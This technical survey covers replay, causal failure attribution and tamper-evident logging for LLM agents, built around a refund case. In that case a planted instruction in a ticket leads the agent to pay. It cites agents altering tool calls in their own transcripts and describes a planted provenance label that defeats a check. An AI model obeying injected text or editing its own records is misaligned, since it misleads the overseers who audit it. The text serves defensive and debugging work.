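*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a program that matches requests to recorded responses outside the harness. A proxy sits between the agent and the network and saves every exchange with a model provider or tool. During replay, the agent's program runs again with no outbound network access. The proxy computes a key from each request and returns the response stored under that key. A comparison tool then separates differences in the HTTP headers that may matter from noise, such as headers added by the delivery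 network. According to the program's documentation (Taiwrash, *agrepl*), agrepl works with any programming language and needs no changes to the agent's code.

In 250 replays of five workloads, Mudasiru measured a fidelity of 1.0, and the median step took 98.3 percent less time because no step had to wait for a model. As with any playback, this tests whether responses are stored and matched correctly, not whether the model would produce them again. A proxy captures only network traffic, so something else has to record any local clock readings or random numbers the harness uses.

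### Stopping or branching at a divergence

The first mismatch is the most informative, because later ones may follow from it. Nakajima's strict mode compares the new run with the record event by event and halts at the first difference. His permissive mode returns stored replies where requests match and makes fresh calls where they do not. Suppose the harness stamps each log entry with the current time instead of the recorded time. The permissive replay would finish without reporting the difference, while the strict one would stop at the first stamped entry. An engineer who wants to know whether the harness still behaves as it did should use strict mode.

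To see what the model does with the refund ticket today, the engineer can instead branch the run by playing back steps 1 and 2 and calling the model live from step 3. The new run shares the old record for the first two steps and keeps its own after that. In a 200-step run that branches at step 150, only the steps from 150 on need new model calls.

A run can end differently even when its first steps are replayed exactly. Luan and colleagues verified every replayed step in their 536 failed runs by its hash, but the original failure recurred only 80.78 percent of the time. One reason is that in 71 percent of cases the software replayed just two or three steps before switching to live execution. Replay beat a complete rerun by only 9.8 percentage points in those cases, compared with 25.69 points when nine or more steps were replayed. External services could also respond differently during the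 live part. In one case, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request but refused it during the replay because of too many requests. An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors, all of them reproductions that it had missed.

### Preventing a second refund

No money moves while the software returns recorded results, but a replay that branches into live calls can repeat a payment. Restoring the harness to its state before step 4 does not reverse the $240 refund the shop has already paid, so an agent that continues from there sees the refund as unpaid and may well pay it again.

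*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined how agents resumed after ordinary errors, using recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. In each run, a block of the agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. An estimated 24.6 percent of these recoveries left harm behind (95 percent interval 15.6 to 34.4). Of the 30 confirmed harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an earlier effect. The other ten deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, so a check for repeated calls would not have been enough. Most of the runs came from a few older or smaller models, and the rate may be different for current ones.

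The common protection is an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. How well this works depends on who supplies the identifier. In a pilot with the small model gpt-oss-20b, Trofimov and Novikov asked the model to label its own operations, and harm occurred in 5 of 17 episodes, compared with 6 without labels. The model had given the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its code. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) reports much better results when software around the model attached the identifiers. Duplicates after a redelivered request fell from 74 percent to none, and duplicates of writes that took effect late fell from 68 percent to 7 percent. The harness should therefore derive the identifier itself, as with payment reference 8814-4 in the shop's record.

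It is simpler and safer to give a replay no access to the real payment system. Chawla and Koul recommend pointing any live destructive tool at a sandbox.

### Choosing what to compare

Two runs can match in some respects and differ in others. The table adds the end state to Khatchadourian's levels of comparison and applies them all to the refund.

| Level | A match in the refund case | What could still differ |
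|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Both runs decide to refund | Whether the agent looked up the order |
| Set of tools | Both use the lookup and the refund tool | The order, and how often each ran |
| Order of tools | Both look up the order once, then refund once | The order number or the amount |
| Arguments | Both request $240 for order A-1193 | What the tools returned |
| Results | Both receive the same order record and payment reply | Changes that no tool reported |
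| End state | The shop's database and the customer's balance are the same | The route, and any state outside the comparison |

From the set of tools down to results, a match at each level implies a match at every level above it. If the arguments match in order, for example, so do the order and set of tools. The final decision is separate from these levels, because an agent can use the same tools and reach a different conclusion, or reach the same conclusion with different tools. The end state is also separate, since several routes can lead to it. A scoring test may be coarser still. Trofimov and Novikov cite experiments in which the scorer of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, accepted a duplicated refund.

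The level of comparison to use depends on how the result will be used. Mandl and colleagues define two results, y and y′, as equivalent if they agree on every property that later processing uses. This means π(y) = π(y′), where π picks out those properties. For the payment company, π would include the order number and the amount but not the wording of the confirmation. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent consulted the order record would have to add the lookup to π. Whoever runs the replay should fix π beforehand, because it is easy to find some level at which two runs agree.

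### Decisions and tool sequences in financial agents

Khatchadourian measured how much the level matters, using 2,957 recorded executions of agents on two synthetic tasks. In one, the agent triaged compliance alerts by escalating, dismissing or investigating them. In the other, it fixed, escalated or quarantined faulty data records. Each task had 50 cases, and each configuration (a model reached through a particular provider) ran each case three or eight times. A case counted as unanimous only if all its runs agreed.

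The table gives the share of unanimous cases, in percent, for some of the 12 configurations. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Task and model | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compliance, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Compliance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Data records, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
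| Data records, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |

Some of the gap between Sonnet 4's 84 and 26 percent on the data records may be harmless, for example when two independent lookups run in a different order. But in 44 percent of the cases, at least one run called a tool that another did not. On the compliance task, Sonnet used the same set of tools in every run of all 50 cases, and only their order or repetition varied.

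Tool sequences also sometimes matched when decisions did not. GPT-OSS repeated its sequence of tools on 46 compliance cases but repeated its decision on only 43 of them. An engineer who compared only tool sequences would have called the other three cases reproducible.

The figures describe what the software recorded, which was not always what the model decided. If the program that read the answers could not find a valid decision, it filled in "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data records, and the logs do not mark where it did so. The unanimous decision to quarantine the record with the negative trade price could therefore partly reflect this default. The logs also cannot show whether tool calls with the same name had the same arguments, because the software did not save arguments and results consistently. Perfect agreement can also be meaningless, as when Granite 3.3, a text-only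 model, scored 100 percent on tool order because it never called a tool.

These numbers come from the October 2026 version of the study. Earlier versions also included a correlation, projected results for stress tests, a rule for choosing sample sizes, and a third task whose totals and labels were inconsistent. The current version omits all of these, so any of those figures quoted elsewhere come from an earlier version.

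### How the number of runs affects agreement

The more often an agent runs, the less likely all its runs are to agree. Suppose an agent gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ.

For three runs that is 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73, and for eight runs it is about 0.43. The agent is the same in both cases, but a difference has more chances to appear over eight runs.

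The financial study ran hosted models three times per case and local models eight times, so its percentages are not directly comparable across the two groups. On the data records, GPT-OSS and Sonnet both have 84 percent unanimous decisions, but this need not mean they are equally repeatable. If every case behaved alike and had two possible labels, GPT-OSS would have given its usual label about 98 percent of the time and Sonnet about 94 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because real cases vary in difficulty.

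The chance that two randomly chosen runs agree does not depend on k. In the example, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 whether the agent ran three times or eight. For a disputed decision, the share of replays that match the original run is a more direct figure. If the engineer replays the refund decision 300 times and 288 replays request the refund again, the share is 96 percent, while the unanimity score is zero. None of these figures measures success, since an agent that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score on all of them.

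### Strict and loose checks on the AppWorld runs

Liu and Lu replayed the recorded code of their 71 failed AppWorld runs, varying both how they restored each run and how strictly they judged a match. One set of replays used only the declared settings, including the random seed, and the other also reset the random-number generator before each interaction. With each method, they replayed every run twice in a fresh process, for a total of 284 attempts, and counted a run as matching only if both attempts matched.

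| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator also reset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 | 26 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

With the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strict check. In 25 of them, the replay stopped when the printed text showed a different expiry time for a login token. Liu and Lu then let the rest of the recorded code run, and 24 of the 25 finished with the original database changes and test results. The other was too slow to finish even within ten minutes, so its end state is unknown. Most of the gap of 26 therefore disappears under the looser comparison.

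The remaining four were real differences. Their printed output and test results matched, but rows in the simulated phone app's database differed, including users, text messages and password-reset codes. The test results were still correct, because the tests check what the task required and not every stored field.

The strict check is useful when a live model will continue the run. The recorded code could not react to a different expiry time, but a live model would read the new text as part of its context and might act differently. A comparison that ignores printed text is therefore suitable for checking the final state that fixed code reaches, but not for setting up a branch in which the model takes over.

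### Hidden state

Two replays can pass even the strict check and still produce different results afterwards. Liu and Lu found such a pair when replaying a run with 65 interactions. They reset the generator in one replay but not in the other. Both replays matched the original's printed output, database changes and test results, and both ended with the same database rows. Liu and Lu then made the same additional call in each, requesting a password-reset code for the same email address. Both replays returned the same success message, but their databases now held different codes.

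The two replays had reached the same visible state, but their random-number generators were at different positions, and the next random draw produced the code. Liu and Lu found this difference in both pairs they tested. It disappeared when they set the two generators to the same seed just before the call.

Either reset code would have worked, so this difference was harmless. In a second experiment, a difference in hidden state had a practical effect. The replay that reset the generator before every interaction had produced the same token at every login, while the other replay had produced 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out, which cancels the current token, and then used the first token for one read and one write. The service refused both requests where all the tokens were the same. Where they differed, the first token was still valid, and the write added one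 playlist row to the database. The original comparison did not detect the difference between the tokens because the printed output had shown only the first one. Comparing the arguments in every earlier call could have revealed it.

Comparing copies with each other does not reveal such a fault. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program replaced the model. They restored five copies of each snapshot with the same seed, and the five copies agreed with each other for all 24 states. But the copies differed from the original run, which had continued uninterrupted, in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshot had left out the random number generator's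 position, so every copy started from the same wrong position.

Saving and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing final scores would not have shown the problem, because the program retried failed calls and ended with the same score in all 24 states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how often a restored run agrees with the unaltered original, and reporting that rate before drawing conclusions from a replay.

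*Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines equal states in a way that covers these cases. Two states are equal if they respond the same way to every later action, so a changed configuration file can make them unequal even if it doesn't show in a screenshot. An engineer can't try every later action but can try the ones that matter. Before branching the refund run at step 3, the engineer would make the same order lookup in the restored copy and in a second copy rebuilt by replaying the run from the start, then compare the replies and the stored data.

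### Stating a replay result

A statement such as "the refund was reproducible" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The settings reported with it should be the ones the software actually sent. In the financial study, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests contained no temperature, so the models ran at the provider's default.

The timing of the comparison also matters. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after the scoring program had run instead of before, the number of matching runs fell from 42 to 35 with the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the generator reset. This happened because the scorer had switched the export code to a different copy of the database, not because the data was damaged.

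The last column shows how the shop's engineer might report the 300 replays.

| State | Include | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| What was held fixed | Kind of replay, starting state, code and model versions, settings sent, random key, and source of each tool result | Playback of steps 1 and 2, then a live model call at step 3; harness 5.3.1; original weights, serving software and key (8814, 3, 0) |
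| What was compared | Reference run, level of comparison, fields ignored, and when the comparison took place | Recorded run 8814; tool, order number and amount; reasoning text ignored; compared before the refund tool ran |
| How often | Number of cases, runs per case, and number that matched, differed or ended unknown | One case, 300 replays: 288 matched, 12 refused, none unknown |
| What was missing | Unrecorded inputs, unfinished runs, calls skipped or stubbed, and state not checked | Other requests in the original batch not recorded; refund tool disabled; payment system's state not restored |

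## Finding the step that caused an outcome

In the refund run, the harness issued the refund at step 4 because the model had requested it at step 3. The links in the trace show this connection, but not which part of the context led the model to make that request.

The engineer can look for the cause by reading the trace closely or having a language model read it. The engineer can also use counterfactual replay, which means changing one step, rerunning the agent from that point, and comparing the outcomes. Reading takes far fewer resources, and since 2025 researchers have measured how often it finds the right step.

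### Finding the step by reading

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and if several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts studied the logs to identify the decisive step in each run. The best of the three methods tested, which showed GPT-4o the log one step at a time, found 14.2 percent of the decisive steps. This figure is the average of four tests, on short and long runs, each with and without the correct answer to the question. On short runs without the answer, the method found 15.3 percent, less than the 19.1 percent expected from random guessing.

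Current models do far better even with simple prompting, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found. Other papers build procedures around a model. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has the model check how each step used the information it received. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has it trace how errors spread and then judge which repair would have made the run succeed. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) uses no language model, only a small classifier based on easily computed features such as a step's position and length.

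The table gives the percentage of decisive steps found. The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 52.

| Source | Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, one step at a time, without the answer | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Cha and colleagues | Small classifier | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o, tracing how errors spread | 50.0 | 32.8 |
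| Guo and colleagues | Checking how steps use information | 54.0 | 31.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Best prompted model (GPT-5.6 Terra on short runs, Opus 4.8 on long) | 52.4 | 39.3 |

The last row comes from part of the benchmark. Its 39.3 percent is 11 of 28 long runs, so a difference of one run would change it by almost four points. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on another model's internal states and beat the strongest method it was compared with by 5.65 points on the short runs and 9.19 on the long ones.

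An example from Guo and colleagues shows why following the links is not enough. A program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A link from the program's output to the agent is accurate but doesn't show which of the two made the mistake. Giving the model a map of such links had mixed results on the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested the map separately. Adding a check of how each agent had used its source raised accuracy on all four, by 2.4 to 3.4 points over the map alone.

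Part of the difficulty is extracting the answer from the model. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found 47.6 percent of the decisive steps in short runs, while the best prompting method for the same model found 14.3 percent. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier had learned from labelled examples, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much information about the decisive step was already in the model.

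### What the right answer means

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, but the experts who labelled Who&When judged what would have happened without running it. In the first round, they marked between 15 and 30 percent of their own answers as uncertain. The "counterfactual verification" in Liao and colleagues' method is also a model's judgement, made without rerunning anything.

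Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to check 596 failed runs of simulated airline and retail service agents. They looked for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 runs, or 11.1 percent, had one. In the others, the goal was still achievable, and the agent usually stopped or handed the customer to a human without finishing. By convention, the point where the agent gave up is labeled as the cause of such a failure, and it usually comes at the end of the run. On three groups of runs with many such failures, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replay could confirm the step responsible.

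That share depends heavily on the task and the agent. It was 87.4 percent for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks. On Who&When's short runs, always picking the first step is right only about 16 percent of the time, so the scores above 50 percent reflect skill at reading runs.

Some benchmarks avoid doubt about which step is at fault by inserting an error at a known step, but this can leave clues to the error's location. On three sets of runs from one such benchmark, Who&When Pro, Guo and colleagues' method found 56.6 to 80.9 percent of the inserted errors. They first had to delete a progress log, because in 636 of 811 runs the altered step was the only one that didn't match its log entry. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in this benchmark that can reveal the altered step.

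Under Naagarajan and Streif's test, the refund run's confirmed decisive step would be the payment, the first change to the shop's database that the correct actions could not undo. But the engineer already knows the payment happened and wants to know why the agent asked for it.

### Changing one step and running forward

Shah treats an agent's run as a structural causal model whose variables are the contexts, actions and tool results. Each variable depends on earlier variables and some randomness, so an investigator can replace one variable, keep the rules for all the others unchanged and see what happens. Shah's software offers five interventions.

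| Intervention | What the investigator does | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Has the same model decide again from the same context | Send the step 3 context to the model again |
| Force an action | Puts a chosen action in place of the model's | Make the agent refuse at step 3 |
| Replace a tool result | Changes what a tool returned | Have the lookup report a delivery 10 days ago |
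| Edit the context | Changes the history before a step | Delete the planted instruction |
| Change the model | Uses another model from that step on | Finish the run with a newer model |

After each intervention the agent continues from the changed step, deciding everything later for itself. Because the model's choices are random, one continuation proves little, so the investigator runs many and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded one. For a redraw,

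effect of step k = P(bad outcome, with step k redrawn) − outcome of the recorded run,

where the recorded outcome is 1 if the run ended badly. Suppose the engineer redraws step 3 a hundred times and the agent refunds in 30. The effect is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, and the 95 percent interval for the refund rate runs from about 22 to 40 percent.

This locates the decision but doesn't explain it. To test the planted instruction, the engineer deletes it from the context and resamples step 3. If the refund rate drops from 30 percent to 1 percent, then at least 29 of every 30 refunds made with the instruction present would not have happened without it. If the rate stays near 30 percent, the planted instruction had little effect, and the engineer should look at the shop's own instructions.

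Redrawing a step also makes the agent redo the steps after it. Shah worked around this problem but found no way to avoid it. If the engineer redraws step 2, the agent will almost certainly look up the order again. It then makes a new decision about the refund, and refuses about 70 percent of the time. Step 2 therefore gets an effect of about −0.70, even though the lookup came out the same. Any step before the real decision can look important in this way.

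Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, called the point of commitment. Deciding again at a later step no longer rescues the run. In the refund run, step 4 has no effect because the harness always carries out the request, so the point of commitment is step 3. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run whose decisive step was the second, and the rule picked that step.

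Redrawing a step's action is uninformative if the action cannot change. If the shop ran its model with greedy decoding, the redrawn action would match the recorded one almost every time, and the measured effect of step 3 would be near zero even though the decision was made there. Mahale therefore recommends reporting, with every effect, how often the redrawn action differed from the recorded one. If it never differed, the engineer can force a different action or edit the context instead.

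### Failures that need two steps

Suppose the shop adds a second model call to review refunds, and the shop pays a refund only if the agent requests it and the reviewer approves it. Wrong requests and wrong approvals each occur 30 percent of the time, independently, and both occurred in the recorded run. If the engineer keeps the approval and redraws the request, the chance of a refund falls from 1 to 0.3, a reduction of 0.7. Redrawing only the approval gives the same reduction. The two reductions add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps reduces the chance by only 0.91, from 1 to 0.09.

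The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, removes the double counting. Start with every step redrawn and restore the steps to their recorded actions one at a time. A step's contribution is the increase in the chance of failure when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S is the set of steps already restored, and v(S) is the chance of the bad outcome when those steps are held fixed and the rest are redrawn. Restoring the request first raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.3, and restoring it second, after the approval, raises the chance from 0.3 to 1. The request's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. The approval has the same value, and the two values add up to 0.91, the total increase from 0.09 to 1.

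Shah built an artificial run with this kind of joint failure, caused by two steps, and included a third step that played no part. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for the third. They summed to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps, since there are more than a million possible sets S for a run of 20 steps. Shah's software samples random orders up to a fixed limit, pairing each with its reverse to reduce variation. It also makes a new estimate of v(S) each time, because reusing an earlier one would make the results look more certain than they are.

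### Total, direct and mediated effects

Mahale instead addresses the redraw problem by controlling the random numbers that the later steps use. This requires separate definitions for effects that a plain rerun mixes together. In each formula, y is the recorded outcome and E[Y] is the average outcome after the investigator redraws step k. The formulas differ only in what happens to the later steps.

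The total effect with fresh randomness lets them decide again with new random numbers, as Shah's redraws do:

TE_fresh(k) = E[Y, new random numbers after k] − y.

The total effect with the original randomness also lets them decide again, but with the random numbers from the recorded run. A later step then changes only if something that reached it has changed:

TE_same(k) = E[Y, recorded random numbers after k] − y.

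The direct effect holds the later steps to their recorded actions, whatever step k now does:

DE(k) = E[Y, recorded actions after k] − y.

The mediated effect is the part that travels through later decisions:

ME(k) = TE_same(k) − DE(k).

### A four-step chain

Mahale tests these definitions on a chain simple enough to work out by hand. Every action is 0 or 1.

- Step 0 is a coin flip that nothing later uses.
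- Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin flip, and the outcome depends on it.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that nothing uses.
- Step 3, a tool call, draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.9 it copies step 1, and otherwise it does the opposite.

The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, so the retrieval affects it both directly and through the tool call. In the recorded run, the actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, the tool call's random number was 0.770, and y was 1.

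| Step | TE_fresh | TE_same | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, unused | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, unused | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Redrawing step 0 changes nothing by itself, but the retrieval is then also redrawn with fresh randomness and comes up 1 only half the time. The tool call is also 1 half the time, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval directly gives the same average. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every possible run of this chain, so no number of extra runs would distinguish the useless step from the decisive one.

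If the investigator redraws step 0 and keeps the original randomness for the later steps, the retrieval's coin still lands on 1 and the tool call repeats its action, so the effect is exactly 0. If the investigator redraws the retrieval instead, the tool call's random number is still 0.770, which is below 0.9, so the tool call copies the retrieval's new value. The outcome is then 0 or 1 with equal chance, which gives an effect of −0.50. To measure the direct effect, the investigator redraws the retrieval but holds the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 0.5 or 1, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 went through the tool call.

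But a score of exactly 0 does not prove that a step was harmless. In one run in ten, the tool call's random number is 0.9 or more, and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two is then always 1 and the other 0, so y is 0.5 whatever the retrieval does. The retrieval's total effect is therefore exactly 0. Its direct effect is still 0.25 in size, but an equal mediated effect in the opposite direction cancels it. This happened in 18 of 300 simulated runs, and Mahale's program returned zero in all 18. The cancellation is exact only because the two paths have equal weight.

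An investigator who finds a zero should therefore also compute the direct effect, and needs the run's original random numbers to do so properly. One weakness of the direct effect is that holding the tool call at 1 after the retrieval has changed to 0 creates a combination the agent would produce only one time in ten. Mahale advises reporting the probability of the held actions separately for redraws that changed the step and redraws that did not, because on this chain the average of the two is always one half.

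Signed direct and mediated effects are clearer than the share of an effect that was mediated, which can exceed 100 percent when the paths oppose each other. Suppose a retrieved document supports approving a refund but also prompts a later check to raise a flag. If two opposing paths like these produce a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, the total effect is +0.30 and the mediated share is 133 percent.

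Mahale also compared the two ways of picking a single step over 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60. Choosing the step with the largest total effect, with the original randomness, picked the retrieval in 52. Both results are valid, since the tool call is the last point at which the outcome could have changed and the retrieval is the step whose own action mattered most. In the refund run, both methods would pick step 3, because the harness has no alternative action at step 4. They could easily differ for an agent with a reviewer or a long plan, so a report that names "the cause" has to state which method it used.

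### Keeping the same randomness when contexts differ

On the chain, "the same random number" has a clear meaning. With a language model, changing a step alters the context of every later step, which changes the probabilities for the next token, so the same random number can select a different token.

Mahale's keyed draws give each step the same random numbers in both runs, but the runs may still choose different tokens where they could have chosen the same one. For example, the model might have three options at a later step, which the sampler lays end to end between 0 and 1.

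| Option | Original probability | Original interval | Changed probability | Changed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Refuse | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| Ask a question | 0.20 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 to 1 |

A draw of 0.25 gives a refund in the original run and a refusal in the changed run, although the probability of refusing is the same in both. The intervals overlap by a total of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the runs agree 80 percent of the time.

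The most they could agree is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In this example, the total variation distance is ½(0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10, so the original and new choices can agree at most 90 percent of the time. A method called maximal coupling reaches this limit. If the original choice has become less likely, the sampler keeps it with probability q/p and otherwise switches to an option that has become more likely. A refund therefore stays a refund with probability 2/3 and otherwise becomes a question, while refusals and questions never change. Each option still has the probability that the changed context gives it.

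The gap can be much larger with a realistic vocabulary. In Mahale's simulations with 32 tokens and a distance of 0.18, maximal coupling agreed 82 percent of the time and shared draws agreed 41 percent of the time. With 100,000 tokens at the same distance, agreement stayed at 82 percent for maximal coupling but fell as low as 0.4 percent for shared draws. Maximal coupling requires both the original and the new probabilities. If the original ones weren't recorded, an investigator can recompute them with one extra pass through the model per step.

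Long texts diverge even with maximal coupling. If the two distributions differ by only 0.01 at each token, the chance that 100 consecutive tokens all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Numerical variation from a server that is not batch-invariant also affects the estimates, so an effect smaller than the difference between two unchanged replays cannot be distinguished from that variation.

### What remains untested

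Both researchers validated their methods on small artificial structures with known answers. This is a sensible test of the mathematics, and most methods for reading traces have not been checked in any similar way. But Mahale has not tried the coupling methods on a language model, and no one knows in what share of real runs a decisive step would score exactly 0.

Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools, which return prepared answers. These are enough for the refund decision, because the engineer can stop each replay as soon as the model requests or refuses a refund. The limitation matters more in a longer replay, where the agent might ask the customer for a photograph of the damaged item. Someone then has to make up the customer's reply, and the measured effect depends partly on that reply.

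The number of runs is a practical limit. If an agent makes 20 model calls, continuing the run to the end 100 times from each call takes 21,000 calls. At 30,000 tokens of context per call, explaining one run would take 630 million input tokens. Testing a single suspected step takes far fewer calls. The engineer needs about 200 to compare step 3 with and without the planted instruction.

This extra work would be unnecessary if we could already identify the right step from an ordinary trace. Mahale designed an experiment to test this. It would rank the steps of real decisions by features that monitoring tools highlight (how long a step took, how much text it produced and whether it was the final action) and compare those rankings with measured causal effects. Mahale published the full plan, with predictions fixed in advance, but has not run the experiment because no suitable live system was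 available. It is therefore still unknown whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight tend to be the ones that affected the outcome.

### Choosing which steps to replay

An investigator who can't replay every step can rank the steps and replay only the most promising ones. Cha and colleagues trained a program to predict which steps would matter in a replay. It uses 13 features of the trace, such as how many other steps a step connects to, whether it wrote to memory and how uncertain the model was. The training data came from replays that each removed one event to measure how much the result changed.

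The table shows the share of the most influential events that each method included in its five choices, across 37 types of trace. The predictor's figure comes from types that were not in its training data.

| How the five events were chosen | Share found | Replays needed per trace |
|---|---|---|
| The last five | 0.29 | 0 |
| At random | 0.45 | 0 |
| The best-connected | 0.65 | 0 |
| Cha and colleagues' earlier linear formula | 0.73 | 0 |
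| The trained predictor | 0.93 | 0 |
| By replaying a selection of events | 0.91 | 11.8 |

The poor result for the last five events is a reason to be cautious about working backwards from the end of a trace. The predictor's high score also calls for some caution, because most of the traces were converted from sets of test questions and their replays were deterministic. On traces from a live agent, a small Qwen model, the earlier linear formula's ranking had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects, compared with 0.29 for a ranking by connections alone.

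The predictor also learned from removals, which Mahale rejects as an intervention because removing a step puts the agent in a situation it would never normally reach. Removing a step may change the outcome even when redrawing it would not. In the refund run, for instance, removing the order lookup might lead the agent to ask for the order number, while redrawing it would almost always produce the same lookup. The engineer could still use such a ranking to decide where to begin, and then redraw or edit the chosen steps to measure their effects.

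## Protecting the record and meeting legal duties to keep it

The engineer's experiments at step 3 all start from the recorded context. If someone had deleted the planted instruction from the stored ticket after the refund, every replay would test a context the agent never received, and the results would look just as precise. The auditor and the customer have another reason to doubt the record, because the shop wrote it, stores it, and is a party to the dispute.

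### Ways a record can mislead

| Problem | In the refund case | What helps | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Someone changes $240 to $24 in the entry for step 3 | Hash chain and outside witness | Changing entries written since the witness's last visit |
| Deletion | Someone removes the entry for step 4 | Outside witness that keeps the number of entries | Removing entries written since the witness's last visit |
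| Omission at capture | The harness never records a retried payment | Receipts from the payment company, and a comparison of totals | Omitting a step that involved no outside system |
| Different versions for different readers | The auditor's copy includes a manager's approval and the customer's copy doesn't | One Merkle root, which a witness shows to everyone | Deceiving readers who never compare roots |
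| False entry | The harness records an approval that nobody gave | Signature or receipt from the person or system that the entry names | A false statement by that person or system |

The agent itself could change the record. It can alter a log in its working folder as easily as any other file there, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did alter tool calls in their own transcripts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that harness code write every entry to an append-only store that the agent has no permission to change. Shah and Kathrotia tested their software on 240 runs with deliberately inserted faults, and the checks that need no model call added only microseconds.

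A protected store can still receive misleading text through the agent's inputs. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line defeated a simple check of where content came from in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. In the refund case, the complaint template could include a line such as "Source: shop policy". The harness can prevent this by labeling each text according to the tool call that returned it and ignoring any label inside the text.

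The design assumes that the harness is trustworthy and that the operator cannot rewrite the store. An attacker can still flood the harness with events or steer the agent towards a channel that nobody logs.

### A hash chain on three entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entryₖ).

The table shows three successive entries from the shop's log. The hashes are invented and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

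| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order lookup: A-1193, delivered 47 days ago | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Model requests refund of $240.00 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Refund tool pays $240.00, reference 8814-4 | b94a | 2f60 |

Suppose an employee changes the amount in entry 2 to $24.00. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash now gets e305 instead of b94a, so the check fails at entry 2. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with e305, the check fails at entry 3, which still lists b94a as the previous hash. The employee can fix that too by changing the previous hash in entry 3 to e305 and recomputing entry 3's own hash, which becomes 91d7. The chain is then consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, 2f60, could detect the change.

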